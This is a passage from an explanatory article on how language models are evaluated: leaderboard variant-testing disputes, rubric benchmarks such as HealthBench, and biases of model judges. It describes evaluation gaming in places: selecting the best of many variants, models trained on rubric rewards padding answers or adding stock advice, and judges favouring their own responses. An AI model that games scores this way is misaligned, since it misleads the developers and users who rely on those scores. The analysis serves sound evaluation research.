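Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger effect. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though their summary of the same results gives about 100 points for 10 variants. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. LMArena's own simulation of identical variants found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table, which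 would fall to about 12 if a third of the votes were ties counted as half a win, because such ties reduce the random error.

So LMArena's estimate looks right for variants of equal quality. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, roughly four times what chance produces after 3,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the reply, argues that there is nothing wrong with such a gain, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

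Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each extended about 20 points on either side of the score, so a gap of 17 is ordinary. Still, a company that is free to publish only the higher of two such scores benefits from chance. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

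When variants really differ, the disagreement is about what "best" means. The highest-scoring variant is the one Arena's visitors like most. Choosing it is good for everyone who uses it if those visitors reward accuracy and clear explanations. But if they reward length and cheerfulness, a company that tests 27 variants has 27 chances to find the one that suits those tastes, and more votes would only confirm the choice. Testing many variants also gives a company an advantage over rivals that submit a single model, since that model may be better than the variants are on average and still rank below the best of them.

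Private tests also give developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test how much such data helps, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on Arena's prompts without improving on a broader test of knowledge.

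Both sides had something at stake, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena denied favoring large companies and said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

### What Arena changed

LMArena (2025) revised its policy in May 2025 to state that all developers could test several variants before release, and promised to publish a list of models retired from battles. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, it began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in.

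New votes reduce the inflation because no one selected them for being favorable. If a company chose the best of 27 equally good variants after 3,000 votes each, that variant's score would start about 13 points too high on average. Adding 2,000 new votes would cut the excess to about 8 points, and counting only the new votes would remove it.

Arena's rules now also address what happened with Llama 4. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score published before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule.

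Singh and colleagues' proposals went further, calling for a limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena still sets no fixed limit and shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the developer. A company can therefore still test many variants, release the one that Arena's visitors like best, and keep its high score after the new votes arrive, even if that variant doesn't give parents better advice.

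## Rubrics: breaking quality into criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks a response against one by one. Each criterion usually has a point value, positive for things a good response should do and negative for things it should avoid. An evaluator can use a rubric to find out whether a response warned about a dangerous rash, for example, which a vote between two responses doesn't show.

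A reference answer is one complete text, while a rubric lists features that many different texts could have. For example, any response that tells the parent to offer drinks meets a criterion about drinks, whatever words it uses. Graders who give an overall rating each decide what matters and how much, but whoever writes a rubric decides both in advance. Some evaluators apply one general checklist to every request, asking whether each response is accurate, clear and complete. Most of the rubrics below are more specific because each was written for a single request.

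### Scoring the fever responses

Here is a made-up rubric for the question about the four-year-old's fever. The table applies it to the brief and fuller responses from earlier, and to a third that gives good advice about drinks and emergencies but also recommends aspirin.

| Criterion | Points | Brief | Fuller | With aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to get emergency help for a stiff neck or trouble breathing | +10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
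| Says to get emergency help for a rash that doesn't fade under a glass | +7 | No | Yes | No |
| Says to offer plenty of drinks | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 15/22 = 68% | 22/22 = 100% | 7/22 = 32% |

The usual formula, which Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) give in *Rubricon*, is

score = points for all the criteria the response meets / total positive points.

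The response with aspirin earns 10 and 5 points and loses 8, for a score of 7 out of a possible 22. A developer can see from the table that the brief response needs only a sentence about rashes.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 realistic conversations about health. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The benchmark has 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

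*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes how HealthBench is scored. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides whether the response meets it, with no partial credit, and each conversation counts equally however many criteria it has. A single response can score below zero. One that only recommended aspirin, for example, would get −8/22, or −36%. The overall average can't be negative, because the scoring replaces a negative average with zero, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation. GPT-4o's score of 0.0 on the hardest 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI published in 2025, may therefore have been negative before it was replaced with zero.

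According to Inspect Evals, 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, and 16% awareness of context, such as asking for missing information. Only 8% concern the quality of communication, so HealthBench rewards thoroughness much more than good communication.

As with human ratings, a high average can hide rare but dangerous responses. Suppose a model earns all 22 positive points on the fever rubric every time, but one response in 20 also recommends aspirin and scores 64%. The model's average is still about 98%. The problem is easier to see if the evaluator samples several responses to the same request and keeps only the lowest score. With 16 responses, there is a 56% chance that at least one recommends aspirin, so the lowest score averages about 80%.

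### Why doctors scored 13%

Physicians who wrote responses without AI scored 13% on HealthBench. When they could start from responses from OpenAI's September 2024 models, they scored 31%. With the April 2025 models, they scored 48%, about the same as the 49% those models scored on their own.

Doctors can score low for reasons other than lack of knowledge. They rarely write long chat messages to patients, and a short reply misses many completeness criteria even if everything in it is right. They may also disagree about what a response needs. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's physician-written responses don't score highly on its physician-written rubrics.

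The result for the April 2025 models could mean that the doctors found little to improve, or that they made improvements the criteria didn't cover. The scores can't show which explanation is right.

HealthBench has also become less useful for comparing the best models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and reruns medical benchmarks, left it out in November because eight current models scored too close together, with a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

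### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional (2026) tests responses to clinicians instead of the general public. According to OpenMFM's review of the paper, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenAI chose the 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. A physician wrote each conversation and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a final round resolved any ambiguities, so at least three physicians checked every task. About a third of the tasks come from deliberate attempts to make models fail, and OpenAI also favored difficult cases, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday advice is bad.

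For comparison, OpenAI asked physicians in the relevant specialties to write responses with unlimited time and access to the web but no AI. OpenMFM gives these scores:

| Type of task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on care | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

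The largest gap is in documentation, where the clinicians' product scored almost 30 points higher than the model it runs on. The product presumably gives the model instructions or tools that help it meet the rubric criteria. Doctors might also score much higher with similar instructions, so the scores in the table reflect the finished documents more than medical knowledge. On difficult tasks from ordinary use, the product and the physicians were statistically tied.

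### The length penalty

Most criteria reward a response for mentioning something, so a model can raise its score by mentioning more. HealthBench Professional counters this with a penalty for length, which OpenMFM reports as 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

A response of 3,500 characters loses 4.4 points. The penalty rate seems designed to cancel the benefit of writing more. When OpenAI raised GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium, responses grew by about 1,300 characters and raw scores rose by 3.9 points. The penalty for that much extra text is 3.8 points.

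A single rate treats padding and useful warnings the same, which was also a problem with Arena's style control. Both fever responses are well under the 2,000-character threshold, so neither would lose any points. Some versions of the adjustment apparently also reward brevity. For the original HealthBench, LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists a GPT-5.6 model with a raw score of 55.6 and an adjusted score of 57.0, and its responses averaged 1,764 characters.

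*InclusionMed* ran HealthBench Professional on 22 models, with eight responses per task, and published adjusted scores by type of task for the ten best models on its overall index. These are four of them:

| Model | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Patient communication | Pediatrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.6 | 62.5 | 82.0 | 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 49.3 |
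| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.2 | 21.0 | 61.4 | 49.0 |

All ten models scored higher on patient communication than on clinical decisions. DeepSeek's 21.0 on safety and ethics would be easy to miss in an overall score.

The length penalty may explain part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5. Without the penalty, Opus passed more of the accuracy criteria (77.4% against 75.6%, weighted by points) and many more of the completeness criteria (84.2% against 73.9%). A hospital that doesn't mind long responses might reasonably prefer Opus.

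### Writing criteria that graders can apply

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that each criterion test one thing, have a clear condition for passing, and make sense without the other criteria. "Gives good safety advice" doesn't meet the first two requirements, while "Says to get emergency help for a stiff neck" is much easier to check.

Small ambiguities in a criterion's wording can change a score a lot. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) has rubrics for 282 real questions that patients and families sent to a pancreatic cancer charity. Two oncology fellows, doctors in specialist training, independently wrote a rubric for each question. One of their criteria was just the statement that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit against any cancer. One model grader gave a response no points because it didn't mention this, while another gave the same response all 10 points because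 it didn't recommend vitamin C. The revised criterion requires the response to "explicitly state" that the benefit is unproven.

To find such problems, the team had two models grade the same responses, and it rewrote the rubric when their scores differed by more than 20 points. Another model then merged the two fellows' rubrics, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth. The finished benchmark has 3,130 criteria.

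Pass-or-fail criteria also seem easier to grade than finer scales. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on grading students' short science answers. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the model matched the human label 76% of the time. With five, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant", it matched 57% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34. But with a pass-or-fail criterion, the grader must count a vague warning about rashes as either a full warning or none.

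### Specific criteria and shared ones

Writing a new rubric for every request takes a lot of work. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested whether a shared checklist would do as well by having language models choose between a physician's response and a deliberately bad one on HealthBench. The models used no rubric, five general criteria, 37 criteria shared among similar conversations, or the physicians' criteria for that conversation. They chose the physician's response most reliably with the criteria for that conversation. The general criteria often produced ties because both responses met them.

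The test probably exaggerates the advantage, though. To create the bad responses, Dhole asked a model to answer each question in a way that satisfied rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Criteria written for a question are especially good at catching responses aimed at a different one, but telling apart two sensible responses is harder.

*RubricsTree* (2026) offers a compromise for health assistants. A model goes through a shared catalog of criteria and selects the ones that apply to the user's question. Experts have to write each criterion only once, but the catalog can't cover every detail of a particular case.

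### Rubrics written by models

Having a language model write the rubrics would be cheaper still. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines they had given the oncology fellows, along with similar example responses. Its rubrics raised the average score of 22 models by 17.9 points, and the best model reached 95.2%. Eighteen of the models moved by at most one place in the ranking, so GPT-5's rubrics would have ranked these models nearly as well as the fellows' rubrics. But a clinic using them to judge whether a model was good enough would have seen much higher scores.

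Generated rubrics look worse when used to compare responses to a single question. Tkachenko and colleagues had eight fairly strong models answer each question in four benchmarks, then ranked the responses with both generated and expert rubrics. Rankings from GPT-5.1's first-draft rubrics had an average correlation of 0.36 with those from the expert rubrics, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

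Their method, Rubricon, raised this to 0.43 by testing drafts on actual responses:

1. A model writes five candidate rubrics for a request. Rubricon keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's.
2. It then adds criteria for anything missing. For example, a model writes a response that meets every criterion so far, and another looks for what that response still lacks.
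3. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, and those that an evasive response could satisfy.

A correlation of 0.43 is still modest. The two studies are compatible because the models in *PanCanBench* differed a lot in ability, and averaging their scores over hundreds of questions cancelled out many errors in individual rubrics. Rubricon also assumes that the strong model's responses are better, so it could delete a good criterion that the strong model often fails. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics.

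In an example from *RubricRAG*, a woman in labor at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric covers arranging transport with the staff and recognizing specific complications. A model-written rubric is more general, and it scores some criteria backwards. It assigns −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so a response would lose points for being careful. Mistakes like this may help explain why a set of physician-written responses averaged −3.5% on model-written rubrics but 36.6% on the physicians' rubrics.

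Dhole's remedy is to show the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions before it generates its own. This raised the correlation between scores based on generated rubrics and those based on physicians' rubrics from 0.43 to 0.55. It also produced more duplicate criteria that count the same behavior twice, such as one that rewards calling for help and another that penalizes not calling.

Experts make mistakes too. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labor gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a slow labor and takes away 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

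### Whether graders agree with experts

Graders can disagree even on a well-written criterion. Zhao and colleagues checked their model grader, GPT-5, by having two oncology fellows grade responses to 40 questions against 424 criteria. Kappa averaged 0.528 between GPT-5 and the fellows, and was 0.518 between the two fellows. The Decoder reports a similar result for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

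These results support using a model as the grader, but they also show how much the experts disagreed. A kappa of 0.52 is only moderate agreement, even though the fellows just had to decide whether a response met a written criterion. Some disagreements cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a consistently lenient or strict grader shifts the whole score.

Inspect Evals reran HealthBench on 250 conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in the original results. On the hard set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. The smaller sample may account for some of these differences, but rubric scores are hard to compare unless the same model graded them.

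The criteria can also be flawed, and a better grader can't fix a criterion that has no definite meaning. Tkachenko and colleagues used ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks with expert rubrics, but dropped its chemistry section because they found vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

### Merits and errors nobody listed

A rubric gives no credit for a good idea that its author didn't think of. A response about the child's fever might include a warning that some cold medicines also contain paracetamol, so giving both could cause an overdose. That may be the most useful sentence in the response, but it adds no points because the fever rubric has no criterion for it.

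Rubric writers can reduce this problem by reading responses before they finish the rubric. The oncology fellows saw responses from four models, and Rubricon's search for omissions has a similar purpose. Evaluators can also ask experts to judge the responses separately from the rubric. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated responses from GPT-5.5 Instant higher than those from other physicians and older models on qualities such as accuracy, communication and completeness. The panel could reward merits that no rubric for the conversation had listed. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the panel may have recognized the model's style.

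Errors that a rubric doesn't list are more worrying. For example, Llama 3.1 8B described Abraxane, a chemotherapy drug, as a targeted therapy. Zhao and colleagues note that rubrics can't list every false statement a model might make, so they checked facts separately, claim by claim as Arena does. They counted a claim as false only if two models with web access both judged it wrong.

The models ranked differently on rubric score and error rate. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error rates, with at least one error in 6% of their responses. Claude models had the lowest rubric scores among the commercial models, mainly because their responses were short. A patient would learn more from o3's response but would also be more likely to read something false.

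### Weights and fatal errors

The points often reflect little more than one expert's sense of what matters, and they can decide which response wins. On the fever rubric, a response that covers only the stiff neck and breathing scores 10/22 (45%), and one that covers only the rash and drinks scores 12/22 (55%). If the author had given the rash 4 points instead of 7, the first response would win, 53% to 47%.

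Evaluators can test whether a ranking depends on the rubric's weights by recalculating the scores with different weights. This takes no further grading, because the grader's verdicts don't depend on the weights. If the models stay in the same order, the exact weights don't matter much for the ranking. Averaging over many requests reduces the effect of random differences in how rubric writers assign weights, but it doesn't help when they all overvalue the same thing, such as completeness.

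A rubric that lets minor merits outweigh a dangerous error is harder to excuse. A response that meets all three positive criteria but recommends aspirin scores 64%, nearly as much as the safe brief response. A harmless response that only says to offer drinks scores 23%, less than the 32% for the aspirin response in the table.

The same thing can happen with real rubrics. The physicians' rubric for the woman in labor has 75 positive points and deducts 10 for advice to grasp the baby's head and pull strongly if the shoulders are stuck. A response that earned all 75 points but included that advice could still score 87%. HealthBench limits every penalty to 10 points, so a dangerous error lowers the percentage score less when the rubric has more positive points.

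One solution is to fail any response that contains a fatal error. PhysicianBench, another test in *InclusionMed*, is stricter and counts a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint. But strict rules also make grading errors matter more. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of criteria, a perfect response has only about a 60% chance of passing ten criteria. It is therefore better to reserve automatic failure for a few errors that nobody would excuse, such as recommending aspirin, and to have a person check those verdicts.

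### Models trained on rubrics

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, which can favor whatever earns points most easily. The three example rubrics that Zhao and colleagues print, on vitamin C, diagnosis and vegan diets, all reward telling the patient to consult their oncologist. That advice alone would earn 23%, 22% and 11% of the available points, respectively. A model trained on such rubrics could learn to add it to every response, even when the patient says her oncologist has already told her to ask someone else.

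Training on rubrics can still produce improvements that carry over to other rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics from Rubricon as the reward, then tested it on 500 other prompts scored with the physicians' rubrics. Its score was 20.5% higher than before training, and 4.5% higher than after training with the best competing method for generating rubrics. Both the prompts and the source of the rubrics differed from those used in training, so the model can't have just learned the particular items it trained on.

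But physicians' and generated rubrics may share weaknesses. If both reward long lists of warnings, a model can raise its score on both by writing longer lists. Rubricon looks for some of these weaknesses by having a model write bad responses that the current rubric might miss, then adding criteria to catch them. Developers can also keep some rubrics out of training and check the results with a measure that works differently, such as a physician panel or the fact-checking in *PanCanBench*.

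### Rubrics for creative writing

Criteria are hardest to write for a poem or a story. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the aspects of writing quality that a judge can check (such as repetition, factual mistakes and misreading the request) from those that depend on taste or culture. They trained models to find and fix the checkable problems, much as a model checks its working in mathematics.

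For each creative request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some criteria specific to the request and others for general qualities such as fluency and creativity. A judge model used the criteria to criticize drafts, and a writer model revised them. The team kept only revisions that raised the score and used them as training examples.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, a judge used the rubric as a guide to compare each finished piece with a good reference piece, rather than relying on a points total. It gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Liu and colleagues chose comparisons because they pick up subtle differences better. The model also received a reward for useful self-criticism, but only if the finished piece at least tied with the reference. Otherwise it could have been rewarded for impressive self-criticism that led to bad writing.

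Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, rose from 71.8 to 83.8, above Claude Sonnet 4 (81.8) and close to GPT-5 (85.9). Readers probably wouldn't agree that such a small model now writes better than Claude Sonnet 4. WritingBench also uses a model to score writing against criteria, so part of the gain may come from learning what such judges score highly.

For the poem about an optimistic goldfish, a rubric could require that it be short, be about a goldfish and sound hopeful. The two competent poems from earlier would both get full marks. Adding "contains a surprising image" might separate them, but the grader would have to decide what counts as surprising, and a plain poem that readers loved would lose points. A grader can use the rubric to reject a poem about a cat, but readers still have to compare the two goldfish poems to decide which is better.

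## Language models as judges and their biases

Asking people to compare every pair of goldfish poems, or to check every response against ten criteria, is slow and expensive. Evaluators often replace the human rater with a model judge, which is a language model or reward model. A model judge can evaluate thousands of responses in a few hours, but its judgments can depend on which response came first, how long each one is, or which model wrote it.

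### How a model judge works

A model judge can score one response, choose between two, or rank a longer list. A reward model simply outputs a number for each response. A language model needs instructions, such as these for comparing two responses to the parent of a feverish child:

> Below are a parent's question and two responses. Compare the responses on accuracy, safety and clarity. Do not let their length or order influence you.
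>
> Question: [the parent's message]
>
> Response A: [one model's response]
>
> Response B: [another model's response]
>
> Explain your reasoning briefly. Then write your verdict on the last line: A, B or tie.

A program fills in the brackets, sends the prompt to the judge and reads the last line of the output. It then converts the letter back to a model's name and records a win, loss or tie. The totals give a win rate or, with many models, Bradley-Terry scores. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the program can also use them to record fractional wins. For example, if "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" has 0.2, Response A gets 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of a win.

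The judge can score each response separately, and the program then averages the scores over many requests. This takes fewer calls than comparing responses in pairs, since ten models need ten scores per request but 45 pairwise comparisons. However, some judges use little of the scale. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated story ideas from 1 to 7, and two of them put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores.

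The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps when the judge might otherwise get the facts wrong. For example, a doctor's answer that rules out ibuprofen for a child with chickenpox could help the judge catch a response that recommends it. But the judge may also mark down good responses for differing from the reference, so on open-ended tasks it is safer to instruct the judge to use the reference only to check facts.

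Two benchmarks made model judging popular in 2023. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge responses to 80 two-part questions, and its verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time, as Soumik (2026) recounts in *Judging the Judges*. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's responses to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is how often the evaluated model wins.

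### Swapping the order

A judge is biased if its verdict changes with a feature irrelevant to quality. An evaluator can test for many biases without knowing which response is better, by changing one such feature and running the judge again.

To test for position bias, the evaluator has the judge compare the same two responses twice, swapping their order the second time. A judge that answers "A" both times has chosen a different response each time, so one of those choices must be wrong unless the responses are equally good.

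*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of 200 science articles, showing each pair in both orders. All the summaries of an article were about the same length, and the judges had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

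The direction of these changes shows that judges favor a position. The rates alone don't, because a judge choosing at random would change its choice half the time. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first for 52% of pairs and whichever came second for only 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose whichever came second for 26% of pairs and whichever came first for 7%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

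Soumik found almost no position bias in five other judges. When he showed them two identical responses, the rates at which they chose the first and the second differed by at most 4 percentage points. However, his judges could call a tie, which is easy when the texts are identical. Position seems to matter more when a judge has to choose between different responses of similar quality.

### Padding, cutting and formatting

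Soumik tested for length bias with 50 pairs in which one response was padded to about 2.8 times the length of the other. He tested for formatting bias with pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds features such as headings, bold text and lists. In the table, a score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version.

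| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favored padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter versions. Its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter version in just six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance. Soumik also cut some responses short, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, including the two that hadn't favored padding.

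The judges' preference for markdown was larger, and people shared it less. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human raters chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97%.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A judge's tendencies also can't be inferred from those of other models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three judges but none in a fourth, Skywork.

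The effect of length is harder to study in ordinary responses, because a longer response may say more. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer of two models' first-draft summaries won 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After each model revised its summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won 57%. The revisions may have caused part of this drop by removing useful details.

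### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Length bias lets a developer raise a model's AlpacaEval score just by making it write more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline model's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the model wins = quality gap + a × length gap + request effect

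The quality gap is constant for a given model and baseline. The request effect accounts for some requests being harder for one model than for the other. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length gap by subtracting the length of the baseline's response from that of the model's, dividing by the standard deviation of these differences, and applying tanh, which limits the effect of very long responses. To calculate the length-controlled win rate, they set the length gap to zero and average the regression's predicted chance of winning over all requests.

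Suppose a model has a quality gap of 0.2 and a length coefficient a of 0.5, and it answers a request whose effect is zero with a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, its log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.58, which is a 64% chance. With the length gap set to zero, its chance is 55%.

Arena's style control adjusts human votes in a similar way, but it estimates one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each model. Both methods tend to penalize useful content. AlpacaEval's regression also can't separate the effects of length and quality when a model's responses are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount.

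### Changing the author's name

An evaluator can test whether authorship affects a judge's decisions by changing the author's name and keeping the response the same. Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences about characters, events, settings and style. The same models then judged the sets. Since the models hadn't written the sentences, their writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen a set.

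The prompt described each set either as the judge's "own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while the true author made no detectable difference. Six of the ten judges scored sets labeled as their own higher than unlabeled sets, and scored sets labeled as another model's lower than unlabeled ones. The team repeated the test with research proposals, which judges scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12.

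Real model names can have a different effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers, and showing the names slightly reduced the models' preference for their own answers. The judges may not have recognized a name like "gpt-5.6-sol" as their own. Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite a test by Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores across three commercial judges.

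Evaluators should hide the author's name from the judge by default, since doing so has no downside. They can't hide authorship when a model judges a draft it has just written in the same conversation.

### When a judge prefers its own responses

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favor its own responses more than their quality warrants, and hiding model names doesn't remove it. Self-preference is harder to test for than position bias because an evaluator can't change who wrote a response while keeping everything else the same, and because a judge may choose its own response when that response is in fact better.

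One way to measure self-preference is to compare the judge's choices with people's. In September 2026, Arena reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. If people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose them in 68%. Better quality alone shouldn't produce this gap, because people should prefer better responses too, but a difference in preferences about style could. A judge that favors markdown more than people do will choose its own responses more often if they contain a lot of it, but it would choose them just as often if another model had written them.

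Another approach uses questions whose answers a program can check. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on math, coding and factual questions. Strong models mostly chose their own answers because those answers were right. On math problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

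These two percentages are compatible because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 such pairs a judge's own answer is right in 95 and wrong in 5. If it chooses its own answer in 93 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, it is right in 93 of the 97 cases where it chooses its own answer (96%), but it also chooses 80% of its own wrong answers.

Even this doesn't prove that the judge favors itself. A model that can't solve a problem may not recognize the right solution, and might choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is

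chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer,

where the competing answer is the same each time. They repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 queries. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to math problems a 54% chance of winning on average, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers a 31% chance, which was 5 points less than it gave the others.

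On average, this correction removed about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. On AlpacaEval's more open-ended requests, where a panel of other models decided which response was better, the correction removed 79%. Some of the remaining self-preference may arise when a judge works through the problem again, makes the same error, and marks its own wrong answer as correct.

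### Comparing responses of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for self-preference among responses of about equal quality. Twenty models responded to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response. The team paired responses with average scores within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own response with the other one in both orders. For each model, the team calculated

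share of pairs where it chose its own response in both orders − the same share for a response by another model.

For comparison, each model also judged pairs written by two other models, with one response in each pair arbitrarily designated as the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in both orders 74% of the time and the target 43% of the time, a difference of 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time and the target 42% of the time, a difference of −23 points. Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three had differences close to zero.

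A model can score near zero and still be a poor judge. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but its choice almost always depended on the order of the responses. It chose its own response in both orders for only 0.7% of pairs, and the target's for another 0.7%.

The method has two other limitations. The responses are equal only according to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores had a correlation of 0.66. Subtracting the second share also doesn't fully remove general preferences for style and length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that likes lists will choose its own list-filled responses unusually often, while an arbitrary target is no more likely to contain lists than the response it is compared with.

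### One answer, eight judges

Ansari and colleagues had different judges rank the same responses. Eight models answered 620 questions that practicing doctors had submitted to a medical search service, and each model then ranked all eight unlabeled answers. If a judge ranks its own answer higher than the other seven judges do, the quality of the answer can't explain the difference. The table shows the average rank of each model's answers, where 1 is best, calculated from the gaps and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report.

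| Model | Place given by the other judges | Place given by itself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
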